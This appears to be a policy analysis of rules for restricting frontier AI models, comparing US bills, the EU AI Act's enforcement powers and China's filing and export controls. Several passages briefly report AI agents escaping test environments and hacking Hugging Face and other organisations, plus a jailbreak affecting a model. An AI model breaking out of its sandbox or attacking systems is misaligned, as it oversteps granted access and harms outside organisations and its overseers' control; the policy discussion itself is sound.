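| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the companies | Stronger state laws survive |
| Anthropic's draft | The government must show a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators who need no licence | Overrides some state laws, in wording Anthropic promised to revise |

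The proposals differ mainly in who has to act first. Under MONITOR, a developer must wait for approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as making the administration's current practice official. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer may release a model unless the government finds a reason to stop it. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would also have to persuade a judge.

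Anthropic understandably prefers that cases go to court first, since that would have prevented an ultimatum like the one it says it received in June. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, but they would sometimes have to rely on classified evidence about a technology they barely know. A short-term order that takes effect at once, followed by a quick hearing, would probably work better.

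The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and before release. The Act would let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities, and it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

The Center for American Progress mentions another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, alongside FRONTIER as an early attempt to deal with dangerous models. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue". A power limited to rogue models would not have covered the Amazon report, which was about human misuse.

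### How an emergency order would work

The July version of FRONTIER sets out a full procedure for restricting a model, which Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes. It would apply to a model's development and internal use as well as its release:

1. The Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that. The order expires after 45 days.
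2. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
3. The developer can ask for a fast administrative hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. After that it can go to the federal district court in Washington, DC, and then to the appeals court.

Each order must state its basis and the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the risk passes. Congress would receive every order, along with a report every six months on how the power is used. A requirement to publish the orders would be a useful addition, since the summary includes none.

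The order of 12 June would have had trouble meeting the bill's test. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving help with a cyber weapon that "is not publicly available". The outputs in the Amazon report, which a small, cheap model could reproduce, fell far short of that threshold. Officials who believed that the jailbreak unlocked the model's full hacking abilities might have had a case, but they would have had to put it in writing and defend it at a hearing.

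The bill doesn't make clear whether a developer can point to other AI models, which was Anthropic's main defence in June. Anthropic could argue that if GPT-5.5 gives the same help, the help is publicly available. But the bill's separate exclusion for information that people can already find counts only sources "other than a foundation model", so the Secretary could reply that Congress wanted other AI models ignored.

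The Secretary's reading fits that exclusion better, but it would let the government restrict one model while comparable models stay online. The sponsors could settle this by adding a sentence that requires the Secretary to consider whether a restriction would reduce the danger.

The time limits give the government a long time to act. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model offline for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding, compared with 18 days in June. If such an order also covered defenders, it could use up most of the 148-day lead that Mythos 5 had over its downloadable equivalent.

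The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might not end surprise export controls, because an official could give a different ground. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could do the same and arguably avoid both the hearing and the deadlines.

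The Center for American Progress suggests a broader protection: disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used". This would close the gap in FRONTIER, because the safeguards would apply whichever law an official relied on.

A congressional override is difficult to design. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive decision just by voting against it. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto, so an override would usually need two-thirds of both houses. Congress could get a similar result by making orders expire after a few months unless it votes to extend them. The president would then need Congress's support to keep a restriction in place.

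### Will a statute soon be out of date?

Critics of legislation say that AI changes faster than Congress can amend a law. The repeated use of one threshold, 10^26 operations, supports them. Biden's 2023 executive order, the Diffusion Rule, California's 2025 law and the July FRONTIER Act all used it, although the models changed enormously in those years.

The bill's sponsors tried to deal with this by having the regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, review the rules on developers' safety frameworks every year and the thresholds at least every two years. But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, even though lowering them would sometimes be necessary.

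Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train when the bill becomes law. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate there would be three halvings before the first two-year review:

10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25

A new model could then have the same capability with an eighth of the computing power, and the law would not cover it. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency when setting thresholds, but that instruction is of little use if the Under Secretary cannot lower them. Congress should let the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold, and should cover any model that tests show has dangerous capabilities, however little computing power went into it.

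A new threshold would also take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The delay gives developers time to prepare and is reasonable for duties such as audits. It is too long for emergencies, which is a good reason to base emergency orders on what a model can do.

The private verifiers are the most adaptable part of the bill. An organisation that wants a licence has to explain how its tests will keep up with new models, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if technology makes its methods obsolete. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, says of AI rules that "freezing them in place won't work", in a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases. He would prefer a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for results in practice. Fathom has an interest in the idea, but his argument is fair, because a statute can set who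 does the testing and what happens after a failure without specifying the tests.

The SAFE AI Act has a different timing problem. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, as Hashim and colleagues point out, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately. The government could therefore halt models for more than a year before the law's ordinary standards applied. Interim standards based on existing public tests would make those first halts easier to predict.

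### Could the industry capture the regulator?

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. Critics of Anthropic suspect something similar. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a public statement in which signatories who disagree about much else in AI accuse the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

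Other parts of the industry have spent money to prevent regulation. The political fund Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the fund received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and that funds supporting AI safety had become a major force. Donors on either side can influence an agency's rules, although only a regulated company gains directly from a lenient test.

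Capture could easily begin with FRONTIER's verifiers, because each of the largest developers would hire its own. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their own mortgage securities. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

Under the July bill, the Under Secretary would have to find that a verifier is independent of the AI industry before granting it a licence, and would generally revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent. These protections are better than those that applied to the rating agencies, but developers could still choose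 a lenient verifier. Having the Under Secretary assign verifiers would remove that choice.

Government testing, as in the SAFE AI Act, avoids the problem of payment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could also be faster and more independent than building a private market. The paper adds that a review requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its views, so they would need to rotate, as resident bank examiners do.

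An agency without its own experts has to rely on what companies tell it, which makes capture more likely. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical staff. The July bill dropped both and never mentions CAISI. It gives almost all the work to a new Under Secretary, whose office it creates in a single definition. A future administration could leave that office nearly empty and still comply with the law.

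The risk of capture is a reason to write a statute carefully, but it is a weak reason to keep the present system, because the largest developers have discussed an unpublished framework with officials and the public can't check whom it favours.

### Does licensing favour large companies?

A licence costs roughly the same to obtain whether a company is large or small. If testing, lawyers and paperwork cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 40% of annual revenue for a company that earned $50 million and 0.4% for one that earned $5 billion. Waiting for approval may also hurt a small company more, since it may have no other product to sell in the meantime.

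Obernolte's office calls the bill "risk-based" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and its heavier duties fall only on companies that spend a great deal on AI:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
- A "large" developer also has to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. It must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years.
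- A "very large" developer also has to hire a verifier. Its revenue must exceed $5 billion and its spending must reach $10 billion.

This mostly answers the objection, because few start-ups spend a billion dollars on AI. But the audit applies only to developers that meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a rich laboratory could put $5 billion into a powerful model, sell nothing, and escape it. Officials could still use the emergency power, though they would know less about the model when they needed to. Spending or capability alone would be a better test of danger than revenue.

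MONITOR's requirement for approval is harder to reconcile with the needs of small developers. American merger law offers a possible compromise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court. A similar rule for AI would give every developer, large or small, a date after which it could go ahead if the government had not responded. The rule would need an exception for when the agency lacked the staff to finish testing a dangerous model, and officials could abuse that exception unless they had to give written reasons.

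### State laws and the November elections

Developers want a single national rule, and many in Congress have tried to pass one. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal AI law must override state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the June draft the best federal framework on offer but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

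The July bill was narrower. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* notes that it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, but would generally let states regulate how people deploy and use AI. By December all three of the main proposals let stronger state laws stand, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

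A single national rule is easier to follow than separate state laws, but its stability depends on federal politics. If a president stopped enforcing it, states that still had their own laws could continue to require disclosure. The drawback of keeping state laws is that developers would have to satisfy several regulators. A federal law could remove much of this duplication, while preserving the states' powers, by letting developers file a single report that counts in every state.

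In September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little agreement in Congress and a president opposed to regulation. The November elections changed the situation in Congress more than the president's position. Democrats won control of Congress and, from January 2027, will choose which bills get hearings. They can also subpoena the unpublished framework and question the officials who wrote it. Neither step requires the president's signature. The administration might resist in court, but secrecy would be harder to maintain.

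Passing a law would be hard. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors of FRONTIER and MONITOR will have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. Democrats therefore need Republican votes, and so far they have few. The July FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. A bipartisan law would also last longer, because the next majority would have less reason to repeal it.

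Meanwhile, the administration keeps making rules. Its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The FRONTIER Act would write a similar requirement into law, but a later task force could drop the current demand as quickly as this one made it.

California may act before Congress does. A report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom and published on 18 November recommends giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns and to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Hashim and colleagues report that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, plans to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, so a law based on them could affect users everywhere, and the state might order a developer to shut down a model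 that the federal government had cleared.

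## How do the European Union and China control access?

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is debating. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand to test a frontier model and tell its developer to withdraw it from the European market. China has required companies to file their public chatbots with the government since 2023, and in October 2026 it proposed controls on sending its strongest models abroad. Neither government is known to have used these rules to withdraw a frontier model, so there is far more to learn from their text than from their use.

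### What the Commission can do

Among model developers, the AI Act places the heaviest duties on those whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning that the models' capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Commission presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the July FRONTIER Act. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that is just as capable. It can raise or lower the threshold as technology changes, whereas the regulator in the American bill could only raise it.

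Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, as the certification firm Nemko Digital explains. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission only gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

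The AI Office, a part of the Commission, does most of the enforcement work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that Congress-style emergency bills tend to merge into one:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. It must give the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline, and warn the developer about possible fines.
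2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It first consults a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

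A developer that refuses a requested measure risks a fine of up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover is above €500 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules on models, refusing access for an evaluation, or giving incomplete or misleading information.

The AI Office can start each stage with a "structured dialogue". If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during these talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. Anthropic's promises to the US government in July were not legally binding. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail.

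Developers also have rights that Anthropic lacked in June. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. It must normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings with the developer, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

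The public has weaker rights. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and security information, and the articles on these powers do not require the Commission to publish its requests, the replies or its evaluations. A developer could therefore learn why it had to restrict a model while its customers learned very little.

A withdrawal under the Act would cover only the EU market, so an attacker in Brazil could keep using the model. A recall could not delete weights that people had already downloaded. But European users would lose access only if their own regulator had found a reason, whereas the US government's June order cut them off.

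### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act leaves many details to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can show that they comply with the law by following the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show another way that they meet them.

The code turns the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report to the AI Office:

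- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The time starts when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident ending. These reports go to regulators, not the public.

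Signatories also give the AI Office a report on each new model's risks, tests and safeguards, generally by the time they release it, but they don't have to wait for approval. They must publish summaries of these reports and of their safety frameworks only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. This leaves developers a lot of room to publish little. Lawfare argues that the AI Office's first months of enforcement will determine whether developers take the code seriously.

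### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test came before the Commission's powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and on 31 July Anthropic announced that its own models had hacked three organisations during testing. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies that day.

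By 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests were its first regulatory move under the Act. In a speech on 14 October, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the security questions was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

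Virkkunen did not name any companies. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that the Commission had asked in October for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So the Commission has used the first of its three powers, but no public report shows that it has used the other two.

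### Does the research exemption protect the companies?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its developer puts it on the market. Lawyers quoted in the October reports argued that this exemption covers both incidents because the incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said they could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

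The text partly supports each side. Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Including development would have little effect if the law covered nothing before release. But this general duty to manage risks does not clearly override the law's specific exemption for testing.

The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial run outside a laboratory or simulation to collect data. The agents did reach real systems, but an accidental escape from a simulation does not fit that definition well.

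The Commission's position would be much stronger if OpenAI or Anthropic had already released the models involved, because the exemption covers only the period before a model reaches the market. Even then, both incidents took place before fines became available on 2 August, and EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist at the time of the conduct. The Commission can more safely investigate whether the companies' safeguards have been adequate since August, or fine them for any misleading answers to its requests.

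It also has to do this with a small staff. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and The Next Web put the enforcement unit at 36 people. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That makes the office larger than CAISI, but CAISI does not have to build legal cases.

### The Digital Omnibus

A detailed statute can change before its duties apply. The AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

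The resulting amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for some systems. Companies that had prepared on time had therefore spent money earlier than they needed to. Some of the companies that correctly bet on a delay will probably do so again when the new dates approach.

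The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule despite the amendment. They depended less on the missing standards because the Code of Practice was already available. The Act's dates have been unreliable so far, but its procedure has been fairly stable. The delay was much less abrupt than Lutnick's letter, since companies could read the proposal eight months before it became law, and both the European Parliament and the member states had to agree to it.

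### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They regulate services rather than models, as Hogue-Spears explains in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*. They apply to generative AI that companies offer to the public in China, but not to research or internal tools. Under Article 17, providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots.

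China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in a 2024 technical document, which lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Developers must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

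A Chinese developer therefore knows the pass mark in advance, whereas an American developer outside the White House briefings has not seen the framework. But the Chinese tests mainly concern forbidden content, and a model could pass them and still be very good at hacking into hospital computer systems. Hogue-Spears thinks Beijing could extend the assessment to dangerous capabilities by writing new standards, without a new legal theory. This seems plausible, since Chinese regulators already collect information about training data, algorithms and safety controls.

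The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, publishes lists of the services that have completed the process, with the company and region for each. By April 2025, 346 services had completed it. The CAC does not publish its assessments or a list of the applications it has rejected, so outsiders can't tell how consistently it applies its tests.

The last stage of the process can be quick. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public 16 days after the measures took effect, though ordinary users had waited more than five months since Baidu presented it in March 2023. The CAC can also order a service to suspend operations, and it acts against many small products. It said it had dealt with more than 3,500 rule-breaking apps, agents and other AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign.

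The measures do not specifically address the publication of weights. A developer that only posts a model for download is not obviously offering a service to the Chinese public, so the filing duty seems to begin when someone uses the model to build a public chatbot. Under the 2024 document, a service built on another company's foundation model must use one that the authorities have on file. This makes it hard to build a public service in China on a foreign open-weight model, but it does not stop foreigners from downloading a Chinese one.

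American chatbots are largely absent from the Chinese market because China has approved no American models and American AI companies officially bar Chinese users (MacCarthy, 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*). Many Chinese researchers reach these models through overseas proxies anyway.

### China's limits on foreign access

In July 2026 Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that concern about American models such as Mythos had strengthened the case for protecting Chinese ones. MacCarthy concluded that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, was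 more cautious. He argued that the government had not yet decided how to balance open source and "controllability", both of which Xi Jinping had called for in the same speech.

The proposal that followed on 16 October fits Webster's reading better. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an official announcement, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts. The proposal would ban the export of AI-driven methods for writing and mutating malicious code, and require a licence to export methods for finding software flaws with AI's help.

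The list also covers large models. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, relays the thresholds from a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the global top ten. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the parameter threshold. The draft would also ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data", and restrict exports of models of any size trained on "important data".

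How strictly the rules would treat a restricted model depends on how foreigners get it. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the ministry's explanation.

| Form of foreign access | Treatment under the October draft |
|---|---|
| Chatbot, app, website or API run by the Chinese company | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
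| Full model installed locally abroad | Needs a licence |
| Model on the Chinese company's own overseas cloud | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Technology already published as open source | Outside the controls |

Lutnick's order treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export, while the Chinese ministry looks at whether the technology itself leaves the country. The Chinese approach fits the ordinary meaning of an export better, and it lets companies such as DeepSeek keep their foreign customers.

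It is less sensible as a safety measure. Publishing weights is the only form of access that a developer can't reverse, yet it would get almost immediate approval. The ministry says it wants to support open-source innovation, and open models are also among China's most successful technology exports. The ban on malicious-code technology could in theory cover a general-purpose model that writes exploits. That broad reading would conflict with officials' promise of easy licences for open releases.

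Part of the system took effect on 16 October. Companies must now register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it to a foreign user, and the duty also covers exports that were already under way on that date. They must give details of the recipient, country, intended use and expected value. According to the state-affiliated account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights" by 22 October. The new system did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open model to match Mythos 5 at hacking, on 4 November.

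Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final list by early December. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the registration duty lasts until the final rules take effect.

### Speed, transparency and stability compared

| | What the rules allow | What governments had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
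| EU | Demand information, test a model, and have its developer restrict or withdraw it, with fines for refusal | Sent information requests to more than 30 companies |
| China | Assess public services before launch, suspend them, and license exports of listed technology | Processed hundreds of filings, acted against thousands of smaller AI products, and registered at least two frontier developers for exports |
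| United States | Voluntary review before release, with export controls whose reach over hosted models is doubtful | Cut off two models for 18 days and had OpenAI limit the launch of a third for 13 days |

The American system is by far the fastest at restricting a released frontier model. Four months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, the Commission was still reading their replies. That delay doesn't show how fast it could act in an emergency, because the agents had already left the affected systems and there was no ongoing attack to stop. But the AI Act has no emergency procedure like Rasser's 72-hour review or FRONTIER's provisional order, so officials would have to improvise within a process that mostly lacks deadlines.

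European regulators can move quickly under other laws. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority announced an urgent order against OpenAI over its handling of personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy the same day. Within two weeks the authority published conditions for lifting the order, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The restriction lasted longer than the American one of June 2026, but OpenAI's customers could read the conditions for lifting it.

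China's main advantage in speed is that it checks a service before the public starts using it, so nobody depends on the product yet if an assessment goes badly. That advantage disappears when the danger is a capability the assessment doesn't measure.

The EU and China both publish their procedures and main thresholds, which makes them much more transparent than the United States, whose framework is unpublished. China also invited comments on its export list, and in iFeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) a commerce ministry spokesperson said officials had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and the main companies beforehand. It is much harder to find out how either government decides a particular case. A European developer can challenge the Commission in an independent court, where it must defend its reasons. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a developer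 there has little protection if officials depart from the published rules.

China's rules are also easy to change. The ministries imposed the registration duty on the day they announced it. Lutnick's letter also took effect at once, but registering burdens a company far less than withdrawing a model. The spokesperson said the ministries would remove technologies from the list once these were no longer advanced. The "global top ten" threshold would partly do this automatically, since older models drop out as better ones appear. But a developer can't know during training where its model will rank at release, and the ranking may depend on which tests officials choose.

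The EU's powers over general-purpose models are probably the hardest of the three to reverse, because repealing them would take another law. Their stability is still largely untested. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and a court accepts the research exemption, developers will know that much of what happens before release falls outside the Act. If the court rejects it, companies will be accountable to the Commission for tests they run in California.

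## How do access rules affect cooperation between states?

Most countries' access to frontier models depends on decisions by the US government, as America's allies learned from an order in June 2026. Hackers attack across borders, so governments have a strong reason to cooperate on access rules. The June order also gave them a reason to look for other suppliers.

### How allies lost access

The EU lost access to Mythos within days of Anthropic's offer. Chatham House reports that the order also restricted AI safety institutes outside the United States, and argues that this weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a common emergency, such as a financial crash involving AI.

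French politicians reacted especially strongly. Christakis reports in *The Anthropic episode* that most of the potential presidential candidates expressed alarm. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, talked of "a digital colony of the U.S.", and Bruno Retailleau, on the right, said that a nation that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". President Emmanuel Macron, who has called since 2017 for Europe to depend less on others, met Amodei at the G7 summit in Evian a few days later.

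Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that hospitals had been piloting Fable 5 when a foreign government switched it off. The model had been public for only three days, so no hospital can have relied on it much, but a similar order after a year of use would do far more harm.

RUSI reports that European leaders met Trump, Amodei and representatives of other AI companies at the Evian summit, but did not discuss the order and settled nothing. Lutnick's proposal of privileged access for "trusted partners" might have protected the countries he chose, but Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without. No published agreement appears to have followed. If governments return to the idea, they should publish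 the conditions for joining and require written reasons for removing a member. Otherwise a trusted partner could lose access as suddenly as the EU did in June.

### Who has access now?

A Commission spokesman said on 10 September that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). Selected partners had received the model three months earlier (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)).

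The delay used up most of Mythos 5's value as a head start. ENISA had access by day 93 of the model's 148-day lead over open-weight models, which left about 55 days before anyone could download an equivalent. By then Anthropic had also released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

Britain has better access to frontier models. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before the launch, and by December the institute was running Mythos 5 with the safeguards off.

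The unpublished American framework may limit sharing with foreign governments. But ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, a week after its limited launch, so the framework can't have banned all sharing with foreign public bodies, even for a model that OpenAI rated as Critical for cyber capability. It may still require American officials to approve each transfer. Since the US government gets access to covered models first, allies will usually be second at best.

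RUSI says that developers hesitate to give models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. ENISA cannot fine them under the AI Act, so they may have been more willing to work with it.

### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of dependence in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can use it against other states in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or deny access, which they call the chokepoint effect.

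One example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging service that banks use for international payments. In 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure. After the United States abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and SWIFT again suspended Iranian banks, Britain, France and Germany built a separate channel, INSTEX, to keep some trade going. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023. States have a motive to avoid a hub that others have used against them, but they don't always succeed.

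Hosted AI models make it possible both to deny other states access and to watch how they use the models. The June order was a clear case of denying access, but watching is easier to overlook. A provider can record what its customers ask, and under a 2018 law American courts can order an American company to hand over customers' data even when it is stored abroad. If a European agency uses Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in a power grid, American courts may be able to obtain a list of those weaknesses. Some allies would want an alternative for this reason alone.

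Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, rejects the claim that the June order was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. In Christakis's reading, officials wanted the models withdrawn for everybody and used export controls, which apply to foreigners, because these were the strongest legal tool they had ready. Other laws fitted worse, since emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production. Americans also lost the models, which would be odd if the order had been meant to hurt Europe.

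This argument is convincing for 12 June but less so for 26 June, when Lutnick could choose who would get Mythos 5 back and approved only American organisations. He probably did not want to harm Europe, but his decision gave American companies priority over allied defenders.

The motive of the supplier's government matters less to an ally's planning than to the political argument. An ally that depends on a foreign model has to prepare for what that government can do, and in June it showed that it could withdraw a model in an afternoon. Christakis agrees that the dependence is real but thinks Europe would be foolish to renounce the models, since its banks and hospitals need them to find flaws before attackers do.

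### GPS and Galileo

Replacing an American system can take more than a decade and cost billions of euros, as Europe found with satellite navigation. The US military runs GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately limited the civilian signal's accuracy to about 100 metres. European governments worried that the United States could degrade or block the signal in a crisis. In 2002 they approved money for their own system, Galileo, over American objections. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, and the system has cost more than €10 billion.

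The United States had never cut Europe off from GPS, but the possibility was enough to lead Europe to build Galileo, which supports Farrell and Newman's argument. The two sides still cooperated, agreeing in 2004 to make their civilian signals compatible so that a phone can use both. When Galileo failed for nearly a week in July 2019, most people never noticed because their phones kept using GPS.

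AI models are harder to replace than navigation satellites because a frontier model falls behind within months, while a satellite can work for more than a decade. Europe would therefore have to keep paying for new models. AI suppliers also have finer control over who gets access. GPS satellites broadcast the same civilian signal to everyone below them, but an AI company can close one customer's account without affecting other customers.

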